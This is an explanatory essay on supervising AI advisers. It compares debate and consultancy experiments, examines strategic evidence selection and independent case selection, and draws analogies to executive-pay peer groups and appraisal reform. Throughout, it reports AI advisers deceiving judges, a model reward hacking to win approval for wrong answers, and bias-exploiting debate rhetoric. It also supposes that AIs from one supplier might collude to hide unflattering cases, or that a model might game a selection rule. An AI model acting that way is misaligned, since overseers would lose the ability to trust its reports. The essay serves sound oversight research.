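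Consultants arguing for the wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. Some judges asked for contrary evidence but often got none, and then they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it didn't exist. The loan officer has the same difficulty when she sees only defaulters.

A debate largely removes that difficulty, because the opponent can quote the missing passage. But the judge depends on the opponent to find it. In most of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest adviser overlooked a decisive quotation or repeated quotations already used.

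One experiment, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, tested the advisers' quotations and arguments separately. The judge did best when advisers could only quote and worst when they could only argue. So when the quotations were genuine and each answer had a defender, the advisers' own words reduced the judge's accuracy more than their choice of passages did. Even with a debate, the judge answered only about 76% of questions correctly, compared with 92.5% when it could read the whole story.

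### Human advisers and clumsy AI ones

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human advisers, most of them from a university debating team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies ($p = 0.04$). Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, so judges who faced them did only a little better than chance.

Judges saw more of the story in consultancies (5.8% on average) than in debates (3.5%), but the larger sample didn't make up for having only one person choose it. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added consultancies partway through the project and the mix of participants changed.

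The same study tried GPT-4 as an adviser and found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving them. It used about a third of the space it had for new quotations, while human consultants used about four-fifths, and a quarter of what it quoted was repetition. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer when it lied badly or made a good argument for the other side. An honest consultant gave them no comparable sign, so they kept doubting it. Training in helpfulness and honesty may have made GPT-4 worse at deception, and the researchers say they may not have tuned its instructions enough.

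That weakness was unlikely to last. Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. With more versions to choose from, consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and an AI judge's accuracy fell. In debates, the same procedure raised the judge's accuracy because it helped the honest side more.

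Consultancy may look worse in these studies than it would in practice, since a real assistant doesn't argue for the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The AI judges were equally convinced whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judges became much better at spotting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

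### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges of the story questions start with no opinion, unlike most overseers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with strong views about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. They judged factual claims with help from GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it little (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

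The overall result for consultancy was flat, but judges often changed their answers. They switched to the right answer 75% of the time when a consultant argued against their wrong one, and gave up a right answer 51% of the time when a consultant argued against it. In debates, people abandoned correct first answers in 12% to 20% of cases, depending on how confident they had been, compared with 27% to 41% in consultancies. The advantage of debate was clearest for people with mainstream views. Sceptics improved with both arrangements, and the difference between the two was within chance.

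Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the most recent large comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technical subjects, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the two groups started ten points apart, so their final accuracy differed by about nine points, much less than the difference in how far they moved.

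Debate had mixed effects on AI judges, and the paper's title slightly overstates its results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance ($p = 0.068$), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told judges to hold a particular belief about the subject, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

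Part of the explanation may be that the larger AI judges already knew most of the answers, whereas the human judges knew little about the subjects. The advisers could teach these AI judges little, but could mislead them on many questions they would have answered correctly. The 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues is consistent with this. Debate helped AI judges when the advisers had a text that the judge couldn't see. On tasks without hidden text, it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

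### When opposed advisers show enough

One passage can settle a question about a story, but the loan officer wants to know how common defaults are among similar borrowers, and she can't learn that from a single record. The rules about space matter a great deal for questions like hers.

*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) analyses two advisers who want to push a decision in opposite directions. Each has its own pool of genuine records and can withhold any of them. The judge averages the records she sees without allowing for how the advisers chose them.

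Suppose two AI advisers split the records of the 40 close borrowers from earlier, of whom either 18 or 32 defaulted. Each gets 20 records, with the same share of defaulters. The first AI wants the officer to expect a default, and the second wants her to expect repayment.

| Defaulters among the 40 | Each adviser shows any three records | Each record has its own place, shown or left blank |
|---|---|---|
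| 18 (45%) | 3 defaulted, 3 repaid | 9 defaulted, 11 repaid (45%) |
| 32 (80%) | 3 defaulted, 3 repaid | 16 defaulted, 4 repaid (80%) |

When each adviser has three places to fill, the officer sees the same screen in both cases. Adding the second AI has replaced a misleading display with one that looks balanced but contains no information about the default rate. If every record has its own place, which an adviser can leave blank but can't give to another record, the visible records show the true rate. Both advisers still hide every inconvenient record, but the one with few favourable records soon has none left to show.

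The same logic works for evidence that comes in degrees. Adding a record above the officer's current estimate raises it, and adding one below lowers it. One adviser therefore shows everything above the estimate and the other everything below. In Cao and Sun's example, a fifth of the records have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. With equal space for each side, the estimate $c$ settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

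$$\tfrac{1}{5}(9 - c) = \tfrac{4}{5}(c - 4),$$

which gives $c = 5$. If each adviser could instead fill its whole share of the space with its favourite records, 9s and 4s would count equally and the estimate would be 6.5.

An equal word limit, like those in the story experiments, resembles the arrangement that gives each side three places. It does little harm when one good quotation can win the argument, but it would work badly for loan records.

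Cao and Sun's result also needs strong conditions. The pools must be large, the records genuine and the advisers' interests strictly opposed. Giving each side equal space produces the right answer if both pools come from the same kind of population, but it can fail if one side's records are more extreme. The estimate is also noisier than one based on every record. In one of their examples, it is right on average, but selection raises its variance by 25%.

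Their officer is also more naive than many real people. In the loan example, an officer who knew how many places were blank, and which adviser had left them blank, could work out the missing records herself.

### When the second adviser has nothing to add

An opponent can't quote a passage that doesn't exist. In a quarter of the mistaken debates in Khan's study, the right answer was hard to show with quotes, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text. Similarly, neither of the bank's AIs can show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

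A second adviser may also be no better informed than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved programming and logic problems and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with its answers. A weaker AI then judged whether each answer was correct. In three of the five model pairings, adding the critic significantly improved the judge's verdicts, mainly because the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic made no difference in the other two.

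In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and made the judge check less, because the judge treated the critic's objection as testimony instead of a claim to verify. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a bank considering a second AI could first test whether it catches errors that the officer misses. The same study found that one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

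### When both advisers would rather hide the same thing

A debate between two answers gives each side a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's answer, but not to mention a third. Suppose the first AI argues for refusing the loan and the second for granting the full amount, while the bank's records show that applicants like this one usually repay smaller loans. Neither AI gains by showing those records, so the officer may never learn that a smaller loan would suit everyone.

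The problem would be worse if both AIs came from one supplier and had learned to protect its reputation. They could argue fiercely over each applicant and both still leave out cases showing that the supplier's models were unreliable.

None of these experiments tested advisers with a shared interest in hiding something. The researchers instructed most of the advisers to oppose each other or rewarded them for doing so, and Elasky's critics, who could agree, had no reason to protect the other AI. Carro and colleagues used the same model on both sides, as Khan and colleagues did in the debates they showed to human judges. Even without a shared interest in hiding something, copies of a model may overlook the same passage, which would weaken the protection without the judge noticing.

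### When one adviser argues better

An adviser has some advantage when it argues for the right answer. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between AI debaters and found that models were more persuasive when they had the right answer, with a larger gap for stronger models. But an opponent can offset some of that advantage with style.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. Both sides drew on the same facts. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, using jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers used these techniques for guilty and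 innocent suspects alike, so they favoured the rewritten side whether or not it was right.

That is nearly as large as debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy in the story experiments, although the tasks differ. The figure may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also couldn't establish an effect for any one of the four techniques.

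An AI could learn such techniques in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker AI judge decided the rewards. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the rewards came from the correct answers.

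In early runs, however, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. This restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain a real mistake.

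## What would independent selection of examples require?

With a second AI, advisers who want to win still choose the evidence. The bank could take that choice away from both of them. In independent selection, a person or procedure that the system under review can't influence chooses the examples. In the cherry-picking model of Ali and colleagues, both sides did better when the option was picked at random, provided the reviewer could be sure that it had been. Giving an overseer that assurance is the hard part, because the AI could influence the pool, the similarity measure, the choice of cases, their number or their order. Taking one of these away from the AI does little good if it still controls another.

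Nobody seems to have tested independent selection with an AI seeking approval, so the evidence applies only by analogy. Some of it comes from laboratory displays and from software that limits what AI research agents may report. The rest comes from company boards and property appraisers, who have long chosen comparison cases when money depended on the answer.

### Who keeps the records

The bank, or an outside auditor, could store the pool of loan records where the AI can read but not change them. The loan officer can't check thousands of files herself, but an auditor could compare the number of loans in the pool with the number in the bank's accounts, then trace a few, chosen at random, back to the original documents.

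Fully independent selection is possible only if original documents exist. Suppose the AI has handled applications for three years and wrote the summary that the bank stores for each one. Even if the officer drew cases from that archive at random, the selection would be only partly independent, because the officer would see the AI's own account of each case, including any gaps the AI left. Deciding the stored cases again, as Yao and colleagues tried with their faulty precedents, wouldn't solve this, because the new decisions would rest on the same summaries.

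The AI can also shape the pool without writing anything in it. If it persuades officers to refuse everyone in some trade, the bank will never collect evidence that people in that trade repay. The bank could lend to a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and record whether they repay. It would lose money on some of those loans, so it would have to decide how much the information is worth.

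### Whose idea of similarity

A separate program can choose the cases and still depend on the AI. If the program ranks past borrowers by the AI's internal numbers, the ranking will leave out anything the AI ignores. Suppose the AI has never learned that a ski instructor's income falls every summer and then recovers. Its numbers may place the instructor close to people who have lost their jobs, and the program will then show the loan officer those people, even if it wasn't designed to mislead.

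The bank could write its own formula for the recorded figures, and the officer could check it by trying a second reasonable formula. If a small change reverses the outcome on her screen, as rescaling the figures did with the two invented borrowers, she shouldn't rely much on the cases.

Another option is to build the measure from people's judgements, as Liu and colleagues did for butterflies and chest X-rays. They showed online workers a reference picture with two others and asked which looked more like it. They collected 4,000 answers for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays. Then they trained a network to classify the pictures and, at the same time, to agree with these answers. The penalty for disagreeing was

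$$\max\big(d(r, a) - d(r, b) + 1,\; 0\big),$$

where $r$ is the reference picture, $a$ is the one people thought more similar, $b$ is the other, and $d$ is the distance between the network's internal numbers. The penalty disappears once $a$ is closer to $r$ than $b$ is by at least 1.

In the neutral display, workers were far more accurate with this measure than with the ordinary classifier's. On the X-rays, workers who saw one random healthy X-ray and one random X-ray with pneumonia scored 65.9%, about the same as with the ordinary classifier's nearest neighbours ($p = 0.39$). On the insects, workers were more accurate with random examples than with those neighbours. So in both tasks, a selector who ignored the ordinary classifier's measure of similarity and picked one example of each class at random would have helped workers at least as much as the nearest neighbours did.

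The better measure would be hard to spot by eye. Other workers compared the nearest examples that the two measures had found in the class the model predicted. They judged the retrained network's example closer 53.2% of the time for insects and 51.6% for X-rays, and the X-ray result could have been chance. An overseer who wants to check a similarity measure should therefore try it on past cases with known answers and see whether it helps people reach those answers.

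Choosing examples without any input from the AI can make them less useful, though. Liu and colleagues also trained a network on similarity judgements alone and tested it with a simulated user, whose own sense of similarity pointed to the right class 80% of the time. The user was right 77.5% of the time with that network's examples, 89.9% with the ordinary classifier's and 90.1% with the combined network's. People's judgements of similarity can miss the features that decide a case. They can also reflect their prejudices, which the researchers warn could distort a similarity measure built from X-rays.

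The combined network also makes the predictions, so it isn't an independent selector either. The researchers wanted the pictures to reflect how the model reached its answer. That matters more if the officer wants to know why the AI expects a default than if she wants to know whether the applicant will repay. To predict repayment, she can use any measure that helps her predict it correctly.

### Which cases to show

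Even if the bank controls the pool and the similarity measure, it still has to decide which of the 40 close borrowers to show, whether 18 or 32 of them defaulted.

| How the cases are chosen | Screen if 18 defaulted | Screen if 32 defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Six at random | 2.7 defaulters on average | 4.8 defaulters on average |
| Three at random from each outcome | 3 defaulted, 3 repaid | 3 defaulted, 3 repaid |
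| The nearest from each outcome | 1 defaulted, 1 repaid | 1 defaulted, 1 repaid |
| The officer asks for everyone who repaid | 22 records | 8 records |
| The AI picks three defaulters, an opponent picks three who repaid | 3 defaulted, 3 repaid | 3 defaulted, 3 repaid |

The officer can learn anything about how common default is only from the random draw or her own request. The bank could fix this by printing the full count beside the examples, such as "18 of the 40 closest borrowers defaulted". Someone other than the AI would then have to decide how many borrowers to count, since the default rate among the closest 20 might be different.

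Random draws need the least judgement, so they are the easiest to defend, but whoever runs the draw can repeat it and keep the set they prefer. If 18 of the 40 defaulted, a single draw of three has an 8% chance of containing only defaulters. Someone who draws ten times has a 58% chance of getting at least one such set. Fixing the seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random choices, solves this. If the seed comes from a public lottery held after the bank closes the pool, an auditor can repeat the draw and confirm the result.

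A stratified draw divides the pool into groups and samples each one at random. Grouping by outcome guarantees that the officer sees both defaulters and people who repaid. Grouping by difficulty guarantees some hard cases, but someone has to decide which cases are hard. If the bank uses the AI's confidence to decide, the AI's most confident mistakes end up among the easy cases. Similarly, a car that hasn't learned about red lights won't flag them as critical moments. Disagreement between human reviewers is a safer measure of difficulty, if the bank can afford to have several people judge the same file.

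Showing the nearest case for each possible answer helps when the decision depends on small differences, because the officer can see what separates two similar people who had different outcomes. It can also make a poor alternative look reasonable, because she would see one case of each outcome even if 39 of the 40 had defaulted. This design relies on the similarity measure more than any other design does, since a single case represents each answer.

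Letting the officer request examples herself is the only design that allows her to follow up a doubt she already has. She should send her requests straight to the records, since a dishonest adviser can withhold what she asks for, as some did in Khan's story experiments. But the requests' usefulness depends on what she thinks to ask for, and Enke's results suggest that people often don't think of missing evidence. She might also ask only for cases that support what she already believes.

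An opponent can ask the questions she doesn't think of, as in the debate experiments. But it would need its own access to the bank's records and would have to notice the decisive record.

These designs work best together. A random draw can show what is typical, and the officer or an opponent can then look for exceptions.

### How many, and in what order

Random draws are weak at finding rare faults. If a fault occurs in a share $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random examples is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For that chance to reach 95%,

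$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)}.$$

| Share of cases with the fault | Random examples needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Reading 299 examples at ten minutes each would take about 50 hours. If a screen had room for only three, they would reveal a fault present in 1% of cases only 3% of the time. So random draws work for finding common faults but will usually miss rare ones, including very important ones.

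The calculation also assumes that the overseer recognises a fault when she sees it. Ford and Keane's participants identified 43% of the errors in digits from an unfamiliar script. An overseer with that success rate would need 696 random examples to have a 95% chance of noticing a fault that appears in 1% of cases.

Stratifying can sharply reduce the number of cases needed if somebody correctly guesses which group the AI mishandles. Suppose 5% of the bank's applicants are self-employed, and the AI mishandles a fifth of their applications but nobody else's. The overall fault rate is 1%, so the manager needs 299 cases if he draws from all applicants, but only 14 if he draws from the self-employed. He must then remember that the fault rate among the self-employed doesn't apply to all applicants. If the mistakes fall on a group that nobody suspected, he still needs 299 cases.

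The bank should set the number of cases before the AI makes its recommendation. Otherwise the selector or the officer can keep adding cases until they support the desired decision. An auditor can check this by comparing the number requested with the number shown.

The order of the examples is the easiest choice to take away from the AI. The bank could shuffle them, as Liu and colleagues did, with a seed that the auditor can check. Experiments have given conflicting results on how much order matters, but shuffling takes almost no effort. It spreads the effect of order across many decisions without removing it from any one of them. An officer who happens to see the worst default first may still give it too much weight.

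### Fixing the rule before the result

In an example from Hinns and colleagues, the lender looked at two explanations before announcing the criterion that favoured the more flattering one. The lender could rule this out by writing down the pool of candidate explanations, the formula for choosing among them, the number to show and their order before an application arrives. It would then give an auditor a hash of the document, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Any later change to the file would produce a different code, so the auditor could tell whether the lender had kept to its rule.

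The best evidence for deciding in advance comes from AI agents that do research. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that controls which findings an agent may report from brain scans.

1. The agent turns a question into a plan, which names the groups it will compare, the effect it expects and every test it may run.
2. The software locks the plan and computes its hash before reading any outcome data.
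3. Fixed code runs the analysis.
4. Up to five checks decide whether the agent may report the result.

The five checks are whether the result survives a correction for every test tried, whether the analysis allows for differences between scanning sites and equipment, whether the sample was large enough, whether at least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree, and whether the result appears again in other people. The loosest standard uses the first two checks and the strictest uses all five.

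To correct for repeated tests, the software counts the tests the agent declared, the tests in its log and the measurements it analysed, and uses the largest of the three counts. For a claim about a single measurement, it divides the usual 5% threshold by that count, so an agent that tried 20 tests needs a $p$-value of 0.0025 or less. A display could similarly record how many sets of examples the selector looked at before showing one.

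The researchers tested the software on 150 deliberately flawed claims. It accepted at most 3% of them, and none under the strictest standard. Given the same evidence, four other ways of deciding what to report, including a single LLM judge and a panel of three, accepted between 23% and 38%. Screening the panel's verdicts with the strictest standard cut its acceptance of flawed claims from 23% to zero, without removing any accepted finding that the published literature supported.

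Some of this contrast follows from the design, because the flawed claims broke the requirements that the checks enforce. Claims from the published literature are a fairer test, but the advantage is less certain there. The strictest standard accepted 2 of the 19 claims that the literature didn't support, and a single LLM judge accepted 4. Each accepted 41% of the 51 supported claims.

In 42 of the flawed claims, the two groups came mostly from different scanning sites, so a difference between scanners could look like a difference between patients. The LLM judges accepted most of these claims, although their evidence included the link between site and group. The models in Xu's fact-checking tests also reached firm verdicts despite seeing evidence that cast doubt on them. Independent selection can give an LLM judge the right evidence, but the judge may still need a fixed rule that requires it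 to take that evidence into account.

The strict rule blocked 59% of the literature-supported findings. Most of those (87%) did not appear again in the second group of people, so many may not hold in these data. But a bank that applied equally strict rules would probably reject some sound recommendations too. The agent still writes the plan, so it chooses the question and the data.

Wei and colleagues tested rules for reporting results, so their work applies to choosing examples only by analogy. The analogy is close for the agents in Owen's study, which submitted the best of many nearly identical runs. For a loan display, the rule would have to cover every kind of applicant in advance, and some applicants will be so unusual that the nearest records won't help.

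### Would it be enough to publish the examples?

A less demanding alternative is to let the interested party keep choosing the examples but require it to publish its choices. The United States tried this with executive pay. Boards often justify a chief executive's pay by comparing it with pay at "peer" companies they choose themselves. Between 1995 and 2003, the New York Stock Exchange compared its chairman's pay with pay at financial companies many times its size, and at no other stock exchange. His $187 million pay package later became a scandal.

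Faulkender and Yang (2010), in *Inside the black box*, studied the peer groups of 657 large companies in the first year that regulators required boards to name them. They matched each chosen peer with a similar company that the board could have chosen, using industry, size, prominence, the chief executive's role and past movement of executives between firms. For the typical company, chief executives at the chosen peers earned $470,480 (10.7%) more than those at the matched companies. The choice seems to have mattered, because a 1% rise in the median pay of the chosen peers was associated with a 0.58% rise in the company's own pay, while the pay of companies of similar size in the same industry added almost nothing.

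The gap was 18.9% for boards with 16 peers or fewer and 5.65% for boards with more. Faulkender and Yang suggest that a long list of highly paid peers is harder to defend, and that fewer of them can raise the median of a short list. This supports showing more examples when an interested party picks them. The chosen peers usually paid more at 55% of companies, but less at 35%.

A board may also have a legitimate reason to pick highly paid peers, such as competing for the same managers, and some economists explain the whole pattern that way. But the gap was 16.3% at companies with long-serving chief executives and 4.4% at others, which looks more like personal influence.

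Publication didn't remove the gap. In *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?*, Faulkender and Yang (2012) compare the peer groups for 2006, most of which boards had chosen before regulators issued the final rule, with those for 2009. The average gap grew from $1.285 million to $1.553 million, or from 14.05% to 16.99%. Boards had added better-paid peers and dropped worse-paid ones. The gap didn't grow at companies where large institutional investors held more of the shares, perhaps because those investors examined the lists more closely.

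The claim that publication made things worse is less well supported than the claim that it failed to help. When the researchers counted each company once, so that long peer lists didn't dominate, three of their four measures showed no significant change, and the fourth was borderline. The rule also applied to all the companies at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison, and it took effect just before a financial crisis.

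Publishing the peer lists may have worked better once other people had the power to act on them. *Why have CEO pay levels become less diverse* (2026) links the spread of a standard benchmark, based on industry and size, to the combination of published peer lists, firms that advise shareholders how to vote, and shareholder votes on pay. This standard leaves boards less room to pick flattering peers, but pay has also become more uniform across companies that may have good reasons to differ. A bank that used one fixed formula for every applicant would face the same trade-off.

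Publication makes a board's choice of peers easier to check than an AI's choice of examples. Anyone could look up what other listed companies paid, so an outsider could work out which peers a board had left out. A loan officer who sees only the borrowers the AI chose can't do that. But boards could learn from each other's published lists how far they could go in picking favorable peers, and a bank's AI might have no such lists to learn from.

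### Separating the selector from the sale

The United States tried a stronger remedy in mortgage lending. Before lending on a house, a bank needs an appraiser to estimate what the house is worth. The appraiser describes the house, finds similar houses that have sold recently, adjusts their prices for differences, and decides how much weight to give each one. By then the buyer and seller have usually agreed on a price, and an appraisal below it can wreck the sale. Until 2009, lenders could choose appraisers directly, and some appraisers lost business for valuing homes too low.

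The Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which took effect in May 2009, barred loan staff from influencing appraisals and required lenders to keep lending and appraisal work separate. It applied to mortgages that lenders sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. Larger mortgages were exempt, which gave researchers a comparison group.

*The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (Ding and Nakamura, 2015) found that the Code raised the share of appraisals below the agreed price by at least 2.1 percentage points. The Code also made inflated valuations less common, but valuations remained too high on average. *Can regulation de-bias appraisers?* found that inflated valuations fell by 16% among refinancings with large lenders, though the effect was clearest in markets with few sales and little financial distress.

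The reform had drawbacks. Ding and Nakamura estimate that it raised the share of applications that lenders refused for insufficient collateral by 1.2 percentage points. The rate in the exempt group was 5.6%. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, but they came during a housing crash and may have pushed prices down further. Many lenders also began hiring appraisers through management companies, which raised concerns about lower fees, less time on each job and less local knowledge. An independent selector of an AI's examples could likewise know less about the cases than the system it replaces.

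The improvement also faded. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016) report in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* that appraisals matched or exceeded the purchase price in over 98% of sales just before the crash and about 94% in 2009, but that the share had nearly returned to its pre-reform average by 2015. One explanation is that the Code separated appraisers from loan staff but still let appraisers see the agreed price.

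To test this, they found 8,533 repossessed homes that two appraisers had valued within six months of each other, between 2012 and 2015. The first appraiser worked before there was a buyer, and the second knew what the buyer had agreed to pay. The appraisers who knew the agreed price picked comparable sales with higher prices, adjusted those prices up by more, and gave more weight to the expensive ones when a plain average would have fallen short of the agreed price. Their valuations were 4.2% higher on average, after allowing for changes in local prices. In the published version of the study, Eriksen and colleagues put the difference at 4.2% to 8.3% and found that appraisers who knew the agreed price were more than twice as likely to reach it.

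An agreed price is evidence of what a house is worth, so some movement towards it is reasonable. But the appraisers' choices mostly pushed values up to the price or beyond it, which suggests that an independent selector should not see the AI's recommendation. A program needs only the applicant's file, so the recommendation is easy to hide from it. Hiding it from the officer is harder, unless she requests cases before she reads it. This safeguard can't apply to an opponent, which has to know what it is opposing.

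Even then, controlling which cases appear may not be enough. *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Appraisal Bias* (2018) attributes the bias mainly to the weights appraisers give to the sales they choose. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* (Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu, 2024) finds that appraisers also bias values by how they describe houses. In the bank, an AI that can't choose the past borrowers might still write the short description of each one or comment on which of them matters most, so both jobs would have to go to someone else.

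Appraisers were more biased when they often worked with the loan officer or broker. A selection program has no such relationships, though the company that sells it might. But an AI that learns from officers' approvals might change its recommendations in response to how the examples are picked, whereas a house doesn't change in response to how appraisers pick comparable sales. If the selector always shows the nearest five borrowers, the AI could learn to recommend refusing a loan whenever those five look bad, whether or not the applicant would repay.

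The bank therefore has a reason to keep the selection rule secret from the AI, but an auditor needs proof that the bank fixed the rule in advance. The bank can do both by putting the rule in a document with some random text that nobody could guess, giving the auditor a hash of the document at the start, and sharing the document itself only after the decisions are made. Over many decisions, the AI might still work out the rule from what officers approve, so the bank would have to change the rule from time to time and register each new version before using it.
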